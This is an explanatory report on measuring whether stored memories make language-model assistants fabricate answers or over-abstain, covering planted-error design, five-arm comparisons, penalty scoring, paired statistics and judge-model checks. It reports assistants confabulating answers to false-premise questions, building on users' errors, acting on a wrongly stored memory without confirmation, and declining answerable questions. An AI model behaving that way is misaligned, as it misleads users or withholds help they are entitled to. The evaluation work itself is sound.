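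*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a published audit, tested a language model that runs on the user's own device. The model abstained on only 30.9% of 110 questions with a false premise and confabulated an answer to the other 69.1%. It declined one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%). The paper concludes that the model fails to recognize when it shouldn't answer.

Another reading, based on the formulas, is that the model distinguishes the two kinds of question fairly well but very rarely declines. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.0, higher than in the invented example, and a criterion of about 1.5. Even if the true rate of unnecessary refusals were 2%, the top of the paper's range, *d′* would be about 1.6. This reading isn't certain, because the answerable questions may have been much easier than the others or different in style.

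Sensitivity can also change a lot. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) tested two methods of finding mistakes in translated farm machinery manuals, before and after fine-tuning the model. With one method, the share of planted errors found fell from 81% to 65% and false alarms on harmless edits rose from 26% to 32%, so *d′* fell from about 1.5 to 0.85. With the other, detections rose from 19% to 91% and false alarms fell from 32% to 13%, so *d′* rose from about −0.4 to 2.5. The initial value was negative because the untuned model flagged harmless edits more often than planted errors.

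### What makes a planted error fair

A planted error is fair only if the model could have noticed it by checking it against either something else in its input or knowledge it has shown when asked without any context.

For facts about the world, the tester can first ask the model in a new conversation what kind of drug lisinopril is, and plant the error only if the model answers correctly every time. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' headline rates count only the assumptions that a model corrected when the request came alone. Bensal and colleagues scored remembered misconceptions in the same way. ConFiQA uses popular subjects, which is a weaker safeguard because a model may not know a particular fact about a famous person.

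It is harder to decide what a model should answer when a question names something made up. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. Any detailed answer to those 45 is unsupported, which makes marking easy. But a model's training data doesn't cover syndromes first described after its training ended, so it can fairly be expected to reply that it doesn't recognize the name, but not that the thing doesn't exist.

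False premises can also become true. One of Chen and colleagues' requests is about the advantages of Gemini 4.5 over GPT-6.5, and a future release could make those names real. Of the requests that one open model had corrected when they came alone, it went on to build on the error in 68.4% of those with invented versions, the highest rate, and in 28.2% of those crediting an achievement to the wrong person, the lowest. *MultiHoax* (2025) warns that some test questions contain assumptions that are unverifiable rather than false. For example, a question about when a television season will arrive on a streaming service counts as having a false premise only until the season arrives.

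Errors about the user usually have to be checkable from the input. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant makes a suggestion about buying audiobooks, but the user changes the subject and asks when their passport expires. The memory system LangMem stores the suggestion as the user's own choice. When asked to buy another audiobook, all four agents tested follow the stored suggestion without asking for confirmation. This is a serious failure of the whole system, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents can spot errors, because an agent that sees only the stored entry can't discover that it's false.

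A planted error would be fair if the test included the original conversation, or a second entry that contradicts the first and instructions for resolving the conflict. Deng and Sinchaisri dated each memory, and in one arm they told the model to use the most recent value when two disagreed. For a lasting fact such as a blood type, a later date doesn't prove an entry is right, so the best reply would point out the conflict.

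The error shouldn't be recognizable by its style either. *MedFabric* (2026) criticizes medical tests that pair true text written by people with false text written by models, because a detector can separate the two without knowing any medicine. Changing a single word avoids most of this problem. The size of the error matters too. Parekh and colleagues' model found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of reversed meanings, in the runs it completed. *When to Trust Context* (2025) therefore alters passages at four levels, from subtle to blatant. One moderate contradiction, for example, changes the date of an Iranian village's census from 2006 to 1966.

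### Changing only what the model knows about the user

A test of whether personal context affects error detection has to keep the planted error the same while the memories change. The error should therefore be in the question or a document. If it were in a memory, the model would have no error to catch in the condition without memories.

A test of planted errors could use the design of *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which keeps the facts and the question fixed, changes only a saved memory, and measures what important information the model leaves out and whether it tells the user about the omission. The user would ask how many days to take "the antibiotic lisinopril" or, in the clean version, "the blood-pressure drug lisinopril". Each version would run without memory, with ten true but irrelevant facts about the user, and with the same facts about a stranger.

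A further arm could add that the user is a pharmacist. There is some reason to try this, because when one of Chen and colleagues' stronger framings introduced the user as a professor at MIT, GPT-5.1 built on the error in 87.3% of replies, compared with 61.0% for a milder version. But that framing also included a request for text ready to publish, so the job title may not explain the difference. None of the memories should reveal what kind of drug lisinopril is, because "takes lisinopril for high blood pressure" would bias the comparison in favour of memory by giving the model a second way to catch the error.

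To test whether a model misses more errors in memory, the tester can put the same false sentence in the user's memory in one arm and in a leaflet in the other, keeping the rest of the input the same. If the model flags the false sentence less often in memory, but flags clean entries at least as often as clean leaflets, it is worse at detecting errors in memory. If it flags both errors and clean text less often in memory, it may just be less likely to question anything it has stored about the user.

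## How should the comparison with and without context be run and scored?

One extra instruction in a prompt can change how often a model abstains by more than other added text usually does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked 12 versions of four small open models 500 factual questions and gave them a scoring rule that rewarded abstaining. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

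The tester can keep such effects out of a memory test by asking every question under five conditions that differ only in the text supplied, then comparing the results for each question across conditions.

### Five arms

Suppose an invented user asks, "What dose of lisinopril do I take?" The arms would be:

| Arm | Text supplied with the question |
|---|---|
| No text | Nothing |
| Neutral text | Ten dated notes about the history of a canal |
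| Another user's context | Ten notes about someone else who takes lisinopril, without the dose |
| User's context, answer missing | Ten notes about the user, which mention that her dose went up but not what it is now |
| User's context, answer present | The same ten notes, with the new dose of 30 mg |

The text should be the same length in the last four arms, counted in tokens. Each comparison then isolates something different:

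| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Neutral text and no text | Having any extra text in the input |
| Another user's context and neutral text | Personal details on the subject of the question |
| User's context (answer missing) and another user's context | The details being about the person who asks |
| User's context (answer missing) and no text | The whole effect of memory when it lacks the answer |
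| User's context with and without the answer | The one missing fact |

The notes need a label that shows whether they are about the person asking or somebody else. An invented user exists only in the prompt, so any notes under the heading "About the user" describe that user, even if they were originally about someone else.

An easy way to match these two arms is to write pairs of users, such as Maria and Anna, who ask the same question. Maria's notes are the user's own context when Maria asks and another user's context when Anna asks. Over the whole test, both arms then contain the same notes, and only the labels differ.

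The five arms also work for questions about the world. If the question is what Sotorasib targets, one version of the notes could say the user went to a lecture on the drug, and the other could add that the lecturer named KRASG12C as the target. The model may be able to answer correctly in any arm, so here the tester should compare right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Instructions and length

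All five arms could use the instruction "Background text may appear before the question. It may or may not be relevant." An instruction such as "answer from the notes below" would make no sense in the arm without text.

Every arm must also give the same permission to abstain. In Moon's test, models with no scoring rule abstained on 4% of the questions, and adding a line that permitted abstention raised this to 55%. The tester should first try a few wordings on spare questions, because if the models abstain on nearly everything or nearly nothing, there is little room for the memories to change the result. If a careful model abstains on almost every personal question whatever the wording, the test will need many more questions to detect a change.

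Asking for short answers can also change how often a model abstains. In Moon's test, adding this request to the scoring rule lowered abstention from 20% to 9%. The tester should therefore use the same length instruction and output limit throughout, and record how long the replies are.

The tester should ask each question in a new conversation. They should mix questions from all the arms in random order, rather than finish one arm before starting the next, so that a change to the model partway through the test affects every arm.

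### When the layout passes for the memory

The notes also have to look the same in each arm. In *Presentation, Not Mechanism*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a memory method that keeps a ledger of each fact's history and marks replaced values with a simpler method that uses the same extracted facts without those marks. On questions about values that had changed and then changed back, such as a setting that went from 30 seconds to 60 and back to 30, accuracy was 40.8% with the ledger and 22.6% with the simpler method.

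The researchers then ran the ledger with its marking switched off and its layout unchanged. In this comparison, the layout accounted for 15.9 points of an 18.4-point gain. The marking added 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 5.7, so it may have added nothing. A judge model from another company gave almost the same split.

In the paper's example, the model answers "uncertain" when it sees the simpler layout and "30 seconds", the correct answer, when it sees the ledger's layout, even without the marks. But a layout that makes a model more likely to answer could also raise the fabrication rate on unanswerable questions, and a tester could mistake this for an effect of the memories. The notes about the canal should therefore have the same headings, dates and bullet points as the notes about the user. Anyone comparing two memory systems should either put both systems' facts into the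 same layout or, like Jiang and colleagues, test a system's layout with the system's mechanism turned off.

A third method, which only marked outdated facts as no longer valid, still had an advantage under this control, scoring 8.7 points higher in accuracy than the ledger's layout alone. The data came mostly from software discussions and Wikipedia revisions, and the size of the effect probably depends on how hard the text is to read. On clean lists of years and values, all the layouts scored at least 95.7%, so layout could make little difference.

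### Labels and rates

A grader labels each reply correct, wrong or abstained. In the four arms without the dose, any specific dose in a reply counts as fabricated, even 30 mg.

Abstaining when the notes contain the dose is over-abstention only if the model could have answered correctly. *I-CALM* (2026) checks this by asking for a best guess after each abstention. If the model then gives the dose in the notes, 30 mg, it had probably found the note and withheld the answer. If it gives another dose, abstaining spared the user a false answer. The tester should ask for the guess only after saving the first reply, and the original instructions shouldn't mention the follow-up. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* instead counts unnecessary abstentions only on questions that the same model answers correctly from supporting text under one fixed prompt.

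The tester should report separate rates for fabrication in the arms without the answer, and for accuracy and over-abstention in the arm with it.

A single score can hide a very high fabrication rate, as in Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a product that answers questions from a customer's documents, and they compared it with similar products from OpenAI and Google. Each product answered 1,000 questions three times. The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, which made 54 attempts. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 4, as did any answer to one of the 18:

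| | Average score | Right answers | Answered although the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.862 | 94.8% | 12 of 54 |
| Google | 0.793 | 96.8% | 53 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.767 | 86.6% | 9 of 54 |

Google's product came second even though it almost never declined, because the 18 questions were less than 2% of the test. The last column isn't a count of confabulations, because 33 of the 53 answers from Google's product were correct, and the model could have known many of them from training. Questions about an invented user avoid this problem.

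### What a wrong answer costs

A combined score is still useful for deciding whether the benefits of memory outweigh the harm. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a rule with an adjustable threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right is above *t*. A wrong answer loses 3 points when *t* is 0.75 and 9 points when *t* is 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

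On unanswerable questions, every fabricated answer gets the penalty, even a lucky guess. If a model fabricates answers to 20% of these questions with no text and 27% when the user's context lacks the answer, a penalty of 3 gives average scores of −0.60 and −0.81. If the context contains the answer and the model is right 85% of the time, wrong 5% and abstains 10%, its average score is 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.70.

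Compared with no text, memory then raises the score by 1.30 points on each question whose answer it contains and lowers it by 0.21 on each of the others. Memory raises the total unless it lacks the answers to more than about 86% of the questions. With a penalty of 9, this break-even point falls to about 78%. A tester can't calculate the break-even point from the fabrication rate alone, and whether memory raises the total in practice depends on how often real users ask about things that their memories don't cover.

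The tester must also decide whether to tell the model the rule. Kalai and colleagues recommend doing so, because a model that knows the penalty can adjust to it. In their test, four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Moon's smaller models hardly adjusted. When they were explicitly offered "I abstain" as an option, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by less than one point.

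For a test of memory, the main run should leave the penalty rule out of the prompt, because users don't state penalties when they ask about their medication. For a similar reason, Do Rosario and colleagues applied their penalties afterwards, to measure how the products normally behave. A second run could state the rule in the same words in every arm. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) keeps the rest of the prompt fixed when it changes the penalty.

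### A paired analysis of 400 questions

Suppose the tester asks 400 unanswerable questions, once with no text and once with the user's context without the answer. The results, again invented, are:

| | No text: fabricated | No text: abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context: fabricated | 60 | 48 | 108 (27%) |
| With context: abstained | 20 | 272 | 292 (73%) |
| Total | 80 (20%) | 320 (80%) | 400 |

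The fabrication rate is 7 percentage points higher with context. To find out how precise that figure is, let *b* be the 48 questions fabricated only with context, *c* the 20 fabricated only without it, and *n* the 400 questions. The standard error of the difference is

*SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(68 − 1.96) / 400 = 2.0 points*

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 7, so it runs from about 3 to 11 points.

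McNemar's test asks whether a split as uneven as 48 to 20 could easily be chance. If context made no difference, each of these 68 questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, and we'd expect about 34 on each. The test statistic is

*χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 28² / 68 = 11.5*

If there were no real effect, a value this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring, to allow for small samples. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does this, and the correction would give 10.7 here. When there are few disagreements, it is safer to use an exact calculation, like the one in *MameLoshnLM* (2026).

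The other 332 questions don't enter McNemar's statistic because the model did the same thing in both arms. They still count toward the effect size, since the same 28 extra fabrications among 4,000 questions would be a difference of only 0.7 percentage points.

If the analysis ignored the pairing and treated the two arms as separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the interval would run from about 1 to 13. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, because some questions are harder for both. Similarly, some questions are harder for one model in both arms. Pairing here gives about the same precision as doubling the number of questions in an unpaired analysis.

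The estimated effect of context is the net difference of 28 questions, which is the 48 that came out worse with context minus the 20 that came out better. Context didn't necessarily cause each of those changes, because a model's answers vary between runs and some questions would be scored differently even if the tester ran the same condition twice.

The other arms help explain the difference. If the fabrication rate is 22% with the canal notes and 24% with another user's notes, then 2 of the 7 points come from having any text, 2 from personal details on the subject, and 3 from the details being about the user. But with 400 questions, each of these steps has a margin of error of around 4 points. The tester would need about 1,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point step, assuming the answers to a similar share of questions switched between fabricated and not fabricated.

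Testing several comparisons makes a false positive more likely, so the tester should name the main comparison before seeing any results. To test whether memory makes an assistant confabulate more, the main comparison should be between giving the model user context that doesn't contain the answer and giving it no added text. The other comparisons then need a stricter threshold for significance. Moon used Holm's correction, which, for four comparisons, requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

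### Questions about the same user

This calculation assumes 400 independent questions, but a tester might invent 40 users and ask ten questions about each. If one user's notes contain many suggestive half-facts, they may lead the model to fabricate answers to several of her ten questions. Because those answers depend on the same notes, they are not fully independent evidence.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the effect of context on one question predicts its effect on another question about the same user. If that correlation is *r* and there are *m* questions per user, the variance is multiplied by

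*1 + (m − 1) × r*

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1.9, so the 400 questions give as much information as about 210 independent ones. The 95% interval widens from 3–11 points to about 1.5–12.5. With a correlation of 1, the 400 questions would give only as much information as 40 independent ones.

Miller found that correcting for grouped questions can change the standard error substantially. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it. The interval given by do Rosario and colleagues for OpenAI's 12 answers out of 54 is 13% to 35%, which treats three attempts at the same question as independent. If the three attempts always had the same result, there would be only 18 independent observations, and the interval would be about 9% to 45%.

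A simple remedy is to resample whole users. The tester draws 40 users at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference using all their questions. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead, because each one appears in several paraphrases. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for this kind of comparison.

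It's better still to have more users and fewer questions about each. Questions from the same template can also be related. If 50 of the 400 ask for a dose, a model's reluctance to discuss doses will affect its answers to all 50, so the tester should vary the subjects too.

### Asking more than once

Asking each question several times shows how often the model fabricates an answer to it. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

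Averaging repeated answers to each question helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems, in which this reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%.

Collecting four answers to each of 400 questions in each of five arms would produce 8,000 replies per model. That should be affordable, since Do Rosario and colleagues' main run cost less than $900 for about 16,000 calls to the products and 33,000 judge votes.

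Because the four replies to a question are not independent, the tester should calculate the share fabricated for each question in each arm, take the difference between the arms, and average the differences over all the questions. The interval should again come from resampling whole users. *DRBENCHER* (2026) instead takes a majority vote of three runs per question and applies McNemar's test. This is simple, but it loses information. If a model fabricates an answer in one run out of three with context and in none without it, the majority vote is an abstention in both arms.

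Setting the temperature to 0 would also make the answers vary less, but Miller advises against it because doing so changes the behavior under study and can increase the differences between questions. The tester should use the temperature people normally run the model at.

Two extra runs can show whether the test works. In the first, the tester repeats the arm with no text and compares the result with the original. The difference should be close to zero, and a large one would suggest a fault in the procedure. In the second, the tester adds a note that should clearly raise fabrication, such as "the user always wants a definite answer". If the rate doesn't rise, the test may also miss the effect of ordinary memories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes both kinds of check.

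The same paper sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no effect. This matters because a result that is "not significant" may only mean that the test was too small. For example, the tester might set the limit at 3 points and measure a difference of 1 point. An interval from −3 to 5 would then be inconclusive, while an interval from −1 to 3 would support a conclusion of no important effect.

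### Checking the judge model

With thousands of replies, a judge model will have to do most of the grading. Its errors matter most when they differ between arms. For example, a model with memories might reply, "Your notes say the dose went up on 4 May, but they don't give the new one." A judge might mistake this for an answer, but would easily recognize a plain "I don't know" as a non-answer.

Imagine that the true fabrication rate is 20% in both arms and that the judge catches 95% of fabrications in each. If it also wrongly flags 2% of abstentions without context and 8% with context, the measured rates will be 20.6% and 25.4%. The judge alone has produced an apparent effect of almost 5 points. If people label a sample from each arm, the tester can correct for this:

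*true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

For the arm with context, this gives (25.4 − 8)/(95 − 8) = 20%.

Moon's check of a judge model is a good pattern to follow. Raters labeled 300 replies without knowing which model had written each one or what the judge had decided. On a random 240 of those replies, the judge agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time. A simpler program, which matched answers to a list and looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence, agreed 83.8% of the time. But all 240 replies came from one prompt format, so the 97.1% may not apply to the other formats. A tester whose comparison has five arms should check the judge on a sample from each.

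The grading rules also need to define an abstention precisely. For one of Moon's reasoning models, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the first-sentence rule counted only 1%. Both definitions may be reasonable, but they would lead to very different fabrication rates.

For an unanswerable question, the judge only has to check whether the reply gives a specific answer, so it can grade without seeing the notes or being told which arm the reply came from, although some replies will reveal this. Grading should take place in a separate conversation so that the correct answer never reaches the model under test.

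Judges may favor models from their own company. Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the majority verdict, and hid the product names. In earlier runs, the OpenAI judge's vote had decided a grade in favor of an OpenAI product in only 1 of 544 cases. Missing votes were a bigger problem, because one judge reached its daily limit. This affected 815 of 11,080 grades, and adding the missing votes later changed 12 of them, 10 in favor of CustomGPT.ai. In a five-arm test, the same model writes all the replies, so a judge's favoritism should mostly cancel out, but its difficulty with replies that mention memories will remain.

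People should also check the pairs in which the two arms received different scores, since these determine the result. In the worked example, that means 68 pairs, or 136 replies. This check can remove false differences, but finding missed ones requires checking a sample of the other pairs too.

### When the tester can't see the memory

Outside testers can't read everything a commercial assistant has stored about a user, or the instructions that come with that information, but they can control what they tell the assistant. They open new accounts, hold a scripted conversation in each, wait for the assistant to update its memory, and ask the questions in new chats. If the script never mentions the dose, and the account has no connected mailbox or files, the dose can't be in the memory.

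The arms have to change slightly. The baseline is an account with memory switched off, and the neutral arm is an account with conversations about canals. Another user's context can't be supplied directly, because the assistant will treat whatever the account holder says about herself as facts about her. Instead, she can talk about a neighbor who takes lisinopril. In the arm with the answer, she mentions her own dose of 30 mg, but the system may fail to store or retrieve it.

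Asking a question can also change the assistant's memory. If the assistant invents a dose of 20 mg, it may save that and repeat it later. The tester should therefore ask only a few questions per account, in random order, and treat the account as the unit of analysis when calculating the interval. Twenty accounts with five questions each are much better than one account with 100. The tester should also turn off web search where possible and run all the arms over the same days, because companies can update their products without notice.

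Do Rosario and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to treat different products equally. They discovered after the run that the OpenAI and Google products had been instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while their own product, CustomGPT.ai, had not. Google's product also ran on a smaller, cheaper type of model. The gap between 53 and 9 answers out of 54 therefore can't be attributed to the companies' methods alone, although the missing instruction should have put CustomGPT.ai at a disadvantage.

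Comparing one assistant with itself avoids most of these problems. But the company may give the model different instructions when memory is on, so an outside test would measure the combined effect of the memories and those instructions, which is what users experience. To measure how much of that effect comes from the memories, the tester would have to run the original five arms on the underlying model, with the same instructions in each.
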